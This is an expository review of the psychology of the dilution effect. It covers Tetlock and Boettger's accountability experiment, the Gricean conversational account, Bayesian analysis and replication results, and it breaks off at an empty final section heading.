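# Why irrelevant details sway judgments: conversational norms and accountability

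## The dilution effect and what has to be explained

The dilution effect is the tendency of irrelevant information to make a judgment less extreme than the relevant information alone would make it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first with coloured beads and later with descriptions of students, patients, consumer products and criminal defendants. The name likens evidence to a drink, because adding irrelevant facts to a strong one weakens its effect on the judgment.

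The usual illustration comes from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) and a follow-up by Zukier (1982). Participants predicted a student's grade point average, the American summary of marks, which runs up to 4.0. They predicted a high average when told only that the student studied 31 hours a week, and a low one when told only that he studied 3 hours a week. When the description also included a detail such as the number of plants he kept, the predictions moved towards the middle, "sometimes dramatically", according to *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989).

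The 1981 paper also dealt with stereotypes. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, describe an experiment from it in which participants guessed how strong an electric shock a student could stand. When they knew only what the student studied, they guessed that an engineering student could stand a stronger shock than a music student. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as that the student was Catholic, the gap between the two guesses shrank.

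### What counts as irrelevant

Information is diagnostic if it bears on the question at hand and nondiagnostic if it does not. *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017) gives the example of an athlete's doping test. The result matters a great deal to whether the athlete should compete, while the colour of the trousers the athlete wore during the test does not. Whether a detail is diagnostic always depends on the question, so trouser colour would be excellent evidence if the question were which of several people in a photograph was the athlete.

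To decide which facts are irrelevant, researchers run a pretest in which a separate group of people rates each fact. Tetlock and Boettger, who repeated the grade task and added one about a psychotherapy patient, modelled their pretest on the 1981 paper. They showed 45 undergraduates 50 facts about a student and 54 about the patient. The undergraduates marked a fact with a plus if, taken by itself, it suggested a very high grade average (or, for the patient, that he abused children), a minus if it suggested the opposite, and a zero if it had no value for the prediction. A fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters gave it a zero. The facts that passed included that the student plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that his friends think him honest, that he describes himself as cheerful, and that he has never dated one person for longer than two months.

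Facts that are useless individually might still be informative together. Tetlock and Boettger therefore showed the whole nondiagnostic set to 15 more people, who saw no more reason than before to expect a grade above or below average. A fact might also be informative because it marks someone as ordinary. If average students play a bit of tennis, it is reasonable to move a prediction towards the average for a student who does. So the researchers gave another 40 people the option of rating each fact as a sign of an average result. More than 80% still called the nondiagnostic facts nondiagnostic. They were willing to use the "average" option, since more than half of them chose it for 15 of the 50 facts.

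This is careful work, but the raters judged the irrelevant facts without the telling fact beside them. A detail that means nothing alone could mean a little when combined with that fact. For example, a short dating history might look different in someone who spends 31 hours a week at his desk. The 80% rule also allows one rater in five to find a fact informative. Neither problem is likely to be large for the facts about tennis and cheerfulness.

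Useless facts also differ in how much they dilute. Fein and Hilton summarise three of their earlier studies, which compared two kinds of useless fact. Suppose the question is how health-conscious somebody is. Knowing how the person gets on with their parents doesn't help, though people find it useful for many other judgments about character. Knowing that the person bought a notebook before the first day of class helps with almost no judgment. Facts like the one about the parents, which Fein and Hilton call "pseudorelevant", consistently weakened the effect of a stereotype, while facts like the notebook weakened it very little. An explanation of dilution therefore has to account for why a useless fact dilutes more when it sounds like a clue to character.

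### Dilution pulls judgments in from both ends

Extremity is the distance of a judgment from the midpoint or average of the scale. Tetlock and Boettger told their participants, who were Berkeley students, that the average grade at the university was about 3.0 and that they should predict this if they felt they had nothing useful to go on. Predictions of 3.5 and 2.5 therefore both have an extremity of 0.5. For the patient, participants rated the likelihood of child abuse on an 11-point scale whose midpoint was 6. Some read that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, while others read that he volunteered at a school and hoped to adopt a second child. The irrelevant details included an IQ of 110, a skiing injury and a liking for jokes.

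Each figure below is an average over 20 participants whom the researchers had promised complete confidentiality. Other participants expected an interview about their judgments, and the irrelevant facts swayed them more.

| What participants read | Grade task: distance from 3.0 | Patient task: distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.575 | 2.35 |
| The same, plus irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 1.45 |
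| The same, plus more facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 2.65 |
| The same, plus facts pointing the opposite way | 0.175 | 0.15 |

Irrelevant facts made predictions about 45% less extreme in the grade task and about 38% less extreme in the patient task. The direction of the diagnostic evidence did not reliably affect how far predictions lay from the average, so one can convert the grade figures back into grades. The hard worker's predicted average falls from roughly 3.6 to 3.3, and the idler's rises from roughly 2.4 to 2.7. Irrelevant detail therefore moves predictions toward the average, whether the person looked like a good prospect or a poor one.

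The other rows help rule out the explanation that people simply grow more cautious when a description gets longer. Extra facts that pointed the same way as the original ones made predictions slightly more extreme, although the increases were too small to be statistically significant. Participants also did not treat irrelevant facts as counter-evidence. Real counter-evidence pulled predictions closer to the average in both tasks, and in the patient task it cancelled the original evidence almost completely. Participants were also free to ignore the irrelevant facts, because the instructions warned that the information might or might not be useful.

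### How much a useless fact should matter

Probability theory has an exact answer, which is that a useless fact should not matter at all. The calculation needs the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

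Suppose someone knows how many hours a student studies and, on that basis, is 80% sure that his grades are above average. Those are odds of 4 to 1. Now they learn how many plants he keeps. If strong and weak students are equally likely to keep that many plants, the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the belief stays at 80%. Ten more facts of the same kind would also leave it at 80%.

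The same argument applies to predicted grades, even though they are not probabilities. If a fact is equally likely at every grade level, learning it does not change the relative chances of the grades or, therefore, their average.

With beads, the experimenter can set the likelihood ratio without a pretest. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by the psychologist James Shanteau. One box held 70% white and 30% red beads, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew from one box, putting each bead back, and after every two beads participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. The first two beads were white. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the odds were then (0.7 × 0.7) to (0.3 × 0.3), or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about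 84%. Each of the next two pairs had one white and one red bead. A mixed pair is equally likely from either box (0.7 × 0.3 against 0.3 × 0.7), so the right answer stays at about 84%.

The average estimate started too low, at 69.3%, and fell to 64.0% and then 60.6%. The bead case is a cleaner demonstration than the student case in that nobody can dispute the arithmetic. However, a white and a red bead are opposing pieces of evidence that cancel out, which is not quite the same as a fact with no bearing on the question.

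Hotaling and colleagues also use the term "dilution effect" more broadly, to cover weak evidence as well as worthless evidence. They adapt an example in which one witness is confident that she saw the defendant rob a bank, and a second saw only a man of the defendant's height and race. The second testimony is weak, but it fits the defendant and excludes many other people, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. If the ratio were 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 would become 6 to 1, and belief in guilt should rise from 0.8 to about 0.86, but judgments of guilt usually fall when the second testimony is added.

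### How well the effect holds up

Twenty people per condition is a small sample by today's standards, and the effects reported in small published experiments tend to be too large. Larger studies have since had mixed results.

The best recent support comes from judgments of moral character. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged people who had behaved well or badly. Adding nondiagnostic information to the descriptions led participants to judge bad people less harshly and good people less favourably, and the effect was more robust for bad people. McHugh and Igou report that the effect is not explained by humanization, the idea that any everyday detail might make a wrongdoer seem more of a person and so win him some sympathy. The results for good people also count against this explanation, because it is hard to see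 why seeming more human should make a decent person less admirable.

However, a large preregistered study found no evidence of dilution on the original task. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict a student's grade average from diagnostic information, either alone or with nondiagnostic facts added. They varied the nondiagnostic facts so that the result would not depend on one unusual item. Different materials cannot easily explain the failure, since one of the irrelevant facts, that the student describes himself as cheerful, was also among those Tetlock and Boettger used when they found dilution.

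The best-known illustration of the effect is now one of its less secure cases. The failure suggests that dilution happens only under certain conditions, so a theory that predicts it whenever people encounter an irrelevant fact is too broad. The failure does not overturn the moral-character results, which rest on a larger total sample and a different kind of judgment.

### Three answers

Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues observe in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* that researchers have often taken the gap between the calculation and people's answers as proof that people combine information wrongly. That conclusion assumes that participants share the pretest raters' judgment that a fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, and they may not. The raters saw the facts in a list and were explicitly invited to mark them as worthless, whereas the participants saw them in a description that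 a researcher had put together and given them with a question to answer. If participants took the tennis to mean something, their mistake (if it is one) lies in how they interpreted the fact, not in how they combined the information.

One explanation is that people follow the rules of everyday conversation, which let a listener assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, propose this as part of the cause. Tetlock and Boettger propose that being answerable to someone else makes people try to use all the information they have, including useless facts. The rival to both explanations is that people combine evidence badly no matter who supplies it, for instance by averaging strong evidence with weak or by judging how well a person fits a type. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate,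 and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, explain the 1981 results by this matching of a person to a type.

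## The conversational account: listeners assume that what they are told is relevant

The conversational explanation of dilution starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory, in "Logic and Conversation" (1975), of how listeners understand things that a speaker has not literally said. Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk and gets the answer "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". The answer doesn't mention milk, yet any competent speaker of English understands that the milk has run out and that the other person will buy some more.

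Grice's solution was that listeners assume the speaker is trying to help. If there were plenty of milk in the fridge, the supermarket would have nothing to do with the question, and a helpful person would not bring it up. The listener therefore looks for a situation in which the remark would be a sensible answer. Grice called the underlying expectation the cooperative principle: people expect speakers to make their contributions serve the purpose of the exchange. He divided it into four groups of rules, or maxims:

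- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A speaker who follows the maxims of relation and quantity will mention a student's house plants to someone predicting his grades only if the plants have something to do with grades. Listeners therefore make a presumption of relevance: they assume that the speaker mentioned something because it matters to the question.

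The question also shapes what a remark means. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, give the example of "It looks like rain today", which means no in reply to someone suggesting a picnic but perhaps yes in reply to someone wondering whether a drought will ever end. Similarly, someone who has to predict a student's grades will tend to hear a remark about his plants as being about his grades.

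### From conversation to the laboratory

The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz has made the fullest case that this habit explains many supposed errors of judgment. The argument in Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, has four steps:

1. A psychology experiment is a conversation between a researcher and a participant.
2. The researcher chose what to tell the participant.
3. The participant presumes that whatever the researcher chose is relevant to the question.
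4. The participant therefore looks for the bearing of each fact and uses it in the judgment.

An experiment is an unusual conversation because participants can rarely ask what the researcher meant. Survey interviewers, for example, learn to answer requests for clarification with "Whatever it means to you". Schwarz argues that this makes people rely even more on their ordinary assumptions about conversation, since they have little else to go on. Participants cannot know that the researcher chose some of the facts because they are irrelevant.

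Part of the evidence that people look for relevance in what they are told comes from opinion polls. When pollsters ask about an issue they have invented, about 30% to 50% of people typically give an opinion. Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991) asked German students for their view of an "educational contribution", a policy that did not exist. Some students had just estimated average tuition fees at American universities, while others had estimated how much the Swedish government pays its students. Those asked about Sweden liked the "contribution" better, and when the researchers asked what it was, the students drew on the earlier question to define it. They had used the context to give the phrase a meaning they could judge, rather than answering at random to avoid looking ignorant.

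People will even use information that they consider worthless. In a common experiment, participants read an essay arguing for some position and guess what its author really thinks. If a researcher told the author which side to take, the essay reveals little about the author's opinion. Most participants in a study by Miller and colleagues (1984) acknowledged this, but they still inferred that the author agreed with the essay. Wright and Wells (1988) suspected that participants assumed the experimenter had a reason for giving them the essay. They told some participants that the researchers had selected the materials at random from a larger pool and that some of the information might be irrelevant to the questions. These participants read less into the assigned essays. Their inferences from freely written essays did not change, so the notice had not simply made them more cautious.

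The presumption also depends on who is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) found that misleading questions about a car accident distorted participants' later memory of it when the questions came from the researcher, but not when participants thought they came from the defendant's lawyer. A lawyer is trying to win a case, so listeners have less reason to trust the assumptions in the questions.

Schwarz applies the argument to dilution only briefly. He argues that participants consider the irrelevant facts because the researcher presented them, even if they see little value in them. This could also explain why Fein and Hilton's "pseudorelevant" facts dilute more, since a listener can connect health-consciousness to family relationships much more easily than to the purchase of a notebook.

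The argument has two weak points as an explanation of dilution. First, it explains why people use a useless fact, but not why using it should move their judgment towards the middle. A participant who decides that tennis must matter could just as easily conclude that it helps a student's grades. Second, it requires participants to keep presuming that the facts are relevant despite the mild warning in Tetlock and Boettger's instructions. Schwarz expects robust biases to have several causes, and says that conversational processes probably contribute to dilution "to some extent".

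### The engineer, the psychologist and the computer

The main experiment behind the account concerns base rates, or how common something is in a group. In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants that a panel of psychologists had interviewed and tested 100 people. Some participants were told that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Participants then read short sketches of people from the group and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. One sketch described a man who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants thought he was probably an engineer whichever profession was in the majority.

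*Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987 working paper; published as a journal article in 1991) points out how strongly the instructions encouraged participants to rely on the sketches. According to the instructions, psychologists had compiled the sketches from interviews and tests, a panel of experts had done the same task with great accuracy, and participants would earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. Each participant also read five different sketches while the mix of engineers and lawyers stayed the same. Anyone who relied only on the base rate would have given the same answer five times, and might well have wondered why the task needed experts.

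Forty-four students visiting an open day at Heidelberg University's psychology department took part in a test of this reading. Each estimated the probability that "Hans K.", drawn at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, was an engineer. Hans K. was a careful, conservative father of four who liked sailing, working on his house and solving mathematical puzzles.

The researchers presented the task to half the students as a psychology problem, with psychologists as both the source of the information and the experts. They presented it to the other half as a statistics problem, with unspecified "researchers" as the source and statisticians as the experts. Within each half, some students read a typed paragraph by a human author. Others read the same sentences on a computer printout and learned that the computer had drawn them at random from a file on Hans K.

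| Framing | Source of the sketch | Average estimate that he is an engineer | Likelihood ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Psychologist | 76% | 7.4 |
| Psychology | Computer, at random | 40% | 1.6 |
| Statistics | Researcher | 55% | 2.9 |
| Statistics | Computer, at random | 74% | 6.6 |

The last column applies Bayes's rule to the averages. The odds before reading the sketch were 30 to 70, or about 0.43. An estimate of 76% corresponds to odds of about 3.2, which is 7.4 times as high. Students who thought a psychologist had written the sketch responded, on average, as if it fitted an engineer more than seven times better than a lawyer. When the same words came from a random draw, the average estimate was 40%, fairly close to the base rate of 30%, and the ratio was only 1.6. If the source made no difference, a gap this large between the two estimates would arise by chance less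 than once in 200 experiments.

Supporters of the account usually cite this striking result. The statistics version is harder to interpret. There, the computer's random selection raised the estimate from 55% to 74%, although the difference was not statistically reliable (p = .10). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that students took the sentences to be a fair sample of information about the man because random sampling is a respected method in statistics. That is plausible, but they had said beforehand that the effect in this version could go either way, so neither outcome could have counted against their account. Averaged over the two versions, estimates did not differ reliably between the human and computer sources.

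There were also only 11 students in each group, and the computer's version looked different, with each sentence on a new line beside an arbitrary number. Schwarz and colleagues accept that the layout may have contributed. The experiment is also limited as evidence about dilution, because the sketch of Hans K. matches a popular image of engineers and so is of some use. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh a description by where it came from, but showing whether they drop a worthless fact for the same reason would require a test of dilution itself.

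A second experiment, with 48 psychology undergraduates at the University of Illinois, tested whether other cues affect which information participants use. All of them judged a man much like Hans K., again from a group with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When they read about him alone, their average estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 62%. It rose to 73% when they had first read about a different man from the same group, and fell to 51% when they had first judged the same man as a member of a group with only 10 engineers. The students apparently assumed that the researcher was interested in whatever changed between the two cases. Schwarz and colleagues still consider 51% too high, so drawing attention to the base rate did not remove the bias.

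### Why the last thing said seems to matter most

Speakers also convey meaning through the order in which they present information. Krosnick, Li and Lehman (1990), whose work Schwarz reviews, ran seven studies in which participants received a base rate and a description of an individual case. Participants made more use of the base rate when it came second. Tests of their memory made it unlikely that this happened simply because they remembered the latest information best.

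Krosnick and his colleagues explain the result through the maxim of quantity. The first piece of information is enough to answer the question, so listeners assume that a speaker who adds a second thinks it is important. In one study, the researchers told some participants that the order had been chosen at random, and most of the effect disappeared. The effect occurred only when the two pieces of information pointed to different answers.

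Their last study directly tested what people think a speaker means. Participants filled in the gaps in a conversation about buying a car. In one version, the speaker mentioned a brother-in-law's endless trouble with his Saab and then a magazine survey in which Saabs needed fewer repairs than Volvos. In the other, the order was reversed. Most participants filled in the gaps so that the second point seemed more important to the speaker, and most of those participants thought the speaker had bought the car it favoured.

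This reasoning fits the dilution experiments fairly well. Someone who knows that a student works 31 hours a week already has enough to make a prediction, so a researcher who then mentions the plants seems to be making a further point. If so, irrelevant facts should dilute predictions more when they come after the informative fact than before it.

Denis Hilton, who worked with Schwarz on the engineer experiment, and Dulany (1991) describe conversational inference more generally as "itself a form of judgment under uncertainty" in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*. A participant must estimate both what the researcher means and what the facts imply, and the answer reflects both estimates.

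Dulany and Hilton studied the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone. For example, someone might think a woman is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller". This is impossible if the statements are taken literally, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But a listener who sees the two statements together may take "a bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, in which case the answer is not an error. Dulany and Hilton found that participants adopted such readings most often in the cases where they were most likely to rate the combination as more probable.

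The account is attractive mainly because one ordinary habit could explain several findings that otherwise need separate explanations. Its weakness is that after almost any result, one can think of something the participants might have taken the researcher to mean, as the statistics version of the engineer experiment showed. The account is most convincing where researchers predicted the direction of a change in advance, as they did for the psychologist and the computer.

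### A website that misled with true statements

Schwarz and colleagues doubted that people make many of these errors in everyday life, where speakers generally try to be relevant. Powell and colleagues studied a case in which well-meaning speakers failed to do so. The American Diabetes Association had published a list of ten "myths" about diabetes on its website, with an explanation for each. One was that people with diabetes can't eat sweets or chocolate. That is false if taken strictly, but calling it a myth suggests that sweets are no great concern.

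In an earlier study, Powell and his colleagues found that people who read the myths did worse on a test of basic diabetes knowledge than people who had not. Rewriting the myths as questions removed the harm. To the researchers' surprise, adding the association's explanations to the questions brought it back, so their 2020 study focused on the explanations.

The association's explanation about body weight described being overweight as a risk factor, but added that family history, ethnicity and age also play a role, that too many people disregard these, and that most overweight people never develop the disease. Powell and colleagues do not dispute these facts. They argue that readers who presume the other factors were worth mentioning will conclude that those factors matter as much as weight does, and that weight matters rather little. Their revision kept the point that being overweight increases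 the risk, mentioned the other factors in a subordinate clause, and dropped the rest. The association's explanations lowered readers' scores on the knowledge test, whereas the revised versions were educational.

The weight example resembles dilution in that a strong cause seems weaker when listed with others, but it differs in that age and family history are diagnostic of who develops diabetes. The revisions also corrected breaches of all four maxims at once. They removed jargon and vague wording, cut distracting material and moved important points to the front, and any of these changes might help readers learn. The study therefore supports the idea that a careless choice of true statements can mislead people outside the laboratory, but it cannot isolate how much of the harm came from the presumption of relevance.

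### Do listeners notice when a remark makes no sense?

The last step of Schwarz's argument is that participants work hard to find the relevance of what they have been told. People who did this should notice when a remark is completely irrelevant, but many do not. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students discuss a cartoon by instant message for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone from another pair who was discussing a different cartoon. When the researchers described a situation like this to 20 students and professors, all 20 expected the person in it to notice.

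In the first study, the students had to find differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon, and 8 of 19 did not realise that they had received someone else's messages. In the second, they discussed which of the people in the cartoon they would like to spend a day with, and 5 of 15 did not notice the mix-up. Some of the students might have seen only messages that happened to fit, but after the researchers removed the cases without clear signs of a mix-up, 8 of the remaining 26 had still missed it.

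The true share may be higher, because some of the students who gave the right answer in the main studies were probably guessing. When Galantucci and Roberts asked another 20 students the same question after ordinary chats, 6 wrongly believed that their messages had been mixed up.

In *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) controlled what people saw by planting odd messages in their conversations. Students discussed pictures of six famous people, and each received one fake message that appeared to come from their partner. In one study, the message praised someone who was not pictured, such as Oprah Winfrey, as one "of these six". In the other, the message could make a male partner appear to call himself a woman, or a female partner a man, even though the students had met just before. Across both studies, 26 of 68 students (38%) failed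 to notice.

These results are a problem for the idea that listeners check every remark for relevance. They are less of a problem for the presumption of relevance itself, since someone who takes relevance for granted has little reason to check for it. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that the expectation of relevance may even hide the problem by leading listeners to explain odd remarks away. A student who reads about Oprah might assume that their partner has misread a picture, and carry on.

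This reply preserves the presumption, but it leaves open how people dealt with the messages they missed. If they gave the strange remark some meaning, they did what the conversational account expects. If they skipped it, it did not influence them, and a fact has to influence a judgment to dilute it. The experiments did not distinguish between these possibilities. Roberts and colleagues also suggest that people in a friendly chat may care more about keeping it pleasant than about getting the content right. Someone reading a short description to make a prediction has different priorities.

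The reply works better if listeners presume relevance without thinking about it. Eric Igou, who has applied the conversational account to dilution, argued that people apply conversational rules largely automatically. He did so in an online discussion of *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, his review of the role of these rules in dilution and in the effects of wording and order. He cited a study in which he and Herbert Bless presented one argument for a position and one against it. The later argument carried more weight when both came from the same speaker, but not when they came from different speakers. Igou thinks it unlikely that participants stopped to consider why there were one or two speakers.

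In the same discussion, the psychologist Hugo Mercier agreed that people understand remarks intuitively but doubted that this explains dilution. People who know that a researcher picked the facts at random still have to understand all of them, since some may be useful. Mercier thinks that telling people about the random selection reduces dilution later, when they reason about their answer, because it gives them a good reason to leave a fact out. Without such a reason, they use the fact because ignoring it would be hard to justify. If he is right, useless facts should have more influence on people who expect to justify their judgments to someone else.

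## The accountability finding: people who must justify themselves are swayed more

Mercier's suggestion fits the main result of Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 experiment. Irrelevant facts weakened people's predictions about twice as much when they expected an interview about their judgments as when the researchers had promised them confidentiality.

The result was surprising because Philip Tetlock's earlier studies had found that people judged better when they were accountable, meaning that they expected to have to justify their judgment to someone else. One of those studies, from 1983, tested the primacy effect, in which the evidence people see first influences how they interpret the rest. Participants who read about a murder trial did not show the effect if they were accountable, and they also remembered the evidence better.

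A 1985 study examined overattribution, the habit of explaining people's actions by their character or opinions while overlooking the circumstances that pushed them to act. An example is assuming that the writer of an assigned essay agrees with it. Accountable participants made more allowance for the pressure on the writer.

The third bias was overconfidence. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants learned before they saw the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions. These participants predicted more accurately than those who answered anonymously, and their confidence more closely matched their accuracy.

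Another group saw the first 16 answers before learning that they were accountable, and they did not get these benefits. Tetlock (1985) reports in *The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice* that the murder-trial study had the same pattern. This suggests that accountability changes how people take in evidence. If it only made them more careful about what they said, it should have worked just as well when they learned of it late.

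In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) explain when this should happen. People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. People who have already committed themselves to a view mostly look for reasons why they were right. But people who have not yet made up their minds and do not know what the audience thinks have to imagine the objections it might raise, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. Their experiment, in which 325 participants gave their views on capital punishment and three other political issues, supported all three predictions.

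Preemptive self-criticism helps when people might otherwise consider too little, such as by settling on a first impression or forgetting that a researcher told the writer which side to take. In a dilution task, however, only one or two facts are useful, and someone who tries hard to consider everything will also consider the useless ones. Tetlock and Boettger therefore predicted that preemptive self-criticism, which had reduced the other biases, would make dilution worse.

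### The promise of an interview

The participants were 160 undergraduates, who received course credit or $4. They made one prediction about a student called Robert and another about a psychotherapy patient called David. For each prediction, Tetlock and Boettger randomly assigned the participants to 16 groups of 10. The groups differed in whether participants were accountable, which way the diagnostic facts pointed, and what other facts participants received.

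Some participants read only the diagnostic facts, such as Robert studying 31 hours a week or only 3. Others also read the irrelevant facts about his tennis, honesty, cheerfulness and dating. In another version, the added facts strengthened the case. The Robert who studied 31 hours found most of his courses extremely interesting, while the one who studied 3 found them boring and did not want a high-powered career if it meant giving up a relaxed life. In the last version, the added facts conflicted with the diagnostic ones, so the Robert who studied 31 hours was bored by his courses and disliked intellectual activities.

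The descriptions of David followed the same plan. Some participants who read about his violent fantasies and drinking problem also learned that his stepfather had sexually assaulted him and that he had no friends. Others read a conflicting version, in which he had many close friends and volunteered at a school.

Before participants read any of this, the researchers told half of them that their answers would be confidential and that even the experimenter would not know how they had responded. The other half heard that the researchers would interview them afterwards about the types of information people use to form impressions of others, and they signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. Accountability had improved judgment before when, as here, participants learned about it in advance and could not know what the interviewer thought of the people they were judging, in this case Robert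 or David.

After each description, everyone spent five minutes writing down their thoughts. They then made their prediction and rated their confidence in it.

### Dilution roughly doubled

The table gives the average extremity of the predictions, measured from 3.0 for Robert and 6 for David. The last column shows how much the irrelevant facts reduced it.

| Prediction | What participants expected | Diagnostic facts only | Plus irrelevant facts | Extremity lost |
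|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's grades | Confidentiality | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.26 (45%) |
| Robert's grades | Taped interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.51 (82%) |
| Child abuse by David | Confidentiality | 2.35 | 1.45 | 0.90 (38%) |
| Child abuse by David | Taped interview | 2.55 | 0.45 | 2.10 (82%) |

In both tasks, irrelevant details made the judgments of people who expected an interview about four-fifths less extreme. When these people knew only how many hours Robert studied, they put the hard-working Robert's grades about 1.2 points above the idle Robert's. When they also knew about his tennis and his love life, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. Among people who had been promised confidentiality, it fell from about 1.2 points to about 0.6.

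The judgments of David changed even more. When people who expected an interview read only the diagnostic facts, they rated the worrying David about 5 points higher on the 11-point scale than the reassuring one. With the irrelevant facts added, the difference was less than 1 point.

Accountable people responded to irrelevant facts and real counter-evidence in almost the same way. Tetlock and Boettger had considered in advance that accountability might make people better at telling useful facts from useless ones, in which case accountable people should have moderated their predictions only after counter-evidence. Their predictions of Robert's grades were 0.11 from the average after irrelevant facts and 0.075 after counter-evidence. For David, the distances were 0.45 and 0.25. People promised confidentiality distinguished between the two much more sharply, especially for David, whom they rated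 1.45 from the midpoint after irrelevant facts and only 0.15 after counter-evidence.

Accountable participants were also slightly less confident in their predictions overall. Lower confidence was an improvement in Tetlock and Kim's study, where people had been overconfident, but in this study it went along with discounting good evidence for no good reason.

### Were they just playing safe?

A simpler explanation is that people who expect questions avoid bold answers. They can easily defend a prediction of 3.0, and by giving a rating near 6 they avoid accusing anyone of child abuse. If this explanation is right, accountability changed what participants were willing to say but not what they thought. Tetlock and colleagues recognised that moving to the middle of a scale is an easy way to avoid a sharp disagreement with an unknown audience.

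When accountable people read only the diagnostic facts, their predictions were slightly more extreme than other people's (0.62 against 0.575 for Robert, and 2.55 against 2.35 for David). General caution should have made their predictions milder whatever they had read.

Accountable people also made more extreme judgments when they had more good evidence. After reading additional facts that strengthened the case, they put David 3.65 points from the midpoint, while people promised confidentiality put him 2.65 points away. That difference is statistically significant, and it is hard to explain by a fear of extreme answers, particularly on such a serious question. For Robert, the distances were 0.78 and 0.67. The evidence for him is weaker because the test Tetlock and Boettger report combines this difference with the response to counter-evidence, and the result is at the usual threshold for significance.

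Accountability can make people's judgments milder when they have very little to go on. In *Judgeability Concerns* (Corneille, Leyens and colleagues, 1999), 80 Belgian students judged the real opinion of someone whom a researcher had told to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines. The students never saw the essay and learned nothing else about the writer. On a 13-point scale with a midpoint of 7, those who answered anonymously averaged 4.55, so they thought the writer probably held the assigned view. Those who expected to defend their answers in a recorded interview averaged 5.6, over 40% closer to the midpoint.

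Together, the two studies suggest that accountable people ask whether they have good grounds for a firm judgment. They have good grounds to predict high grades for someone who studies thirty-one hours a week, but not to guess someone's opinion from an assigned essay they have not read.

Participants could still have been cautious in a more selective way. Someone who ignores Robert's short relationships might worry that the interviewer will ask why. That worry cannot arise if the description contains only his hours of study, and additional good evidence would make a bold answer easier to defend. Selective caution would therefore produce the same pattern of predictions as a real change of mind. Whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think is one of the four main questions in a later review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), *Accounting for the effects of accountability*.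 For the dilution experiment, the best evidence on this question comes from the thoughts participants wrote down before they made their predictions.

### More complicated thoughts about the same facts

Two coders scored these thoughts for integrative complexity, which measures on a scale of 1 to 7 how many considerations a person distinguishes and how far they connect them. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with answers about capital punishment:

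- **Score 1:** capital punishment is barbaric, and it makes no difference how evil the crime was. The writer sees only one consideration.
- **Score 3:** some crimes seem to demand it, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. The writer sees two considerations but does not connect them.
- **Score 5:** victims and criminals see the matter differently, so the death penalty is acceptable only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. The writer uses both considerations to reach a conclusion.

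The score measures the structure of someone's reasoning, not its quality, so a far-fetched theory about Robert can score higher than the sensible remark that he studies a lot and will probably do well.

When participants had only the diagnostic facts about Robert, accountability made no difference to the complexity of their thoughts, which averaged 1.35 for accountable participants and 1.40 for the others. When the description also contained irrelevant facts, accountable participants averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. The corresponding averages for David were 2.10 and 1.60. Accountable participants also wrote more complex thoughts when the additional facts were useful, so expecting an interview seems to have encouraged them to find meaning in whatever facts they were given.

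These scores are still low. They average about 2, and a response had to state two considerations plainly to earn a 3. Coders gave a 2 for hints of complexity, such as qualifying a claim or recognising uncertainty. This is a problem for the explanation, because people who hedge in writing will probably hedge in their predictions too. The scores may partly reflect the caution that Tetlock and Boettger wanted to rule out.

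The researchers' best evidence against the hedging explanation is that complex thoughts did not always go with mild predictions. Mere hedging should have produced a negative correlation between complexity and extremity in every group. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) Among participants who read irrelevant facts, the correlation was indeed negative, at −.46 in both tasks. Among those who read additional useful facts, it was positive, at .25 for Robert and .23 for David. Neither positive correlation was significant on its own, but both differed clearly from the negative ones.

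### Did complexity cause the extra dilution?

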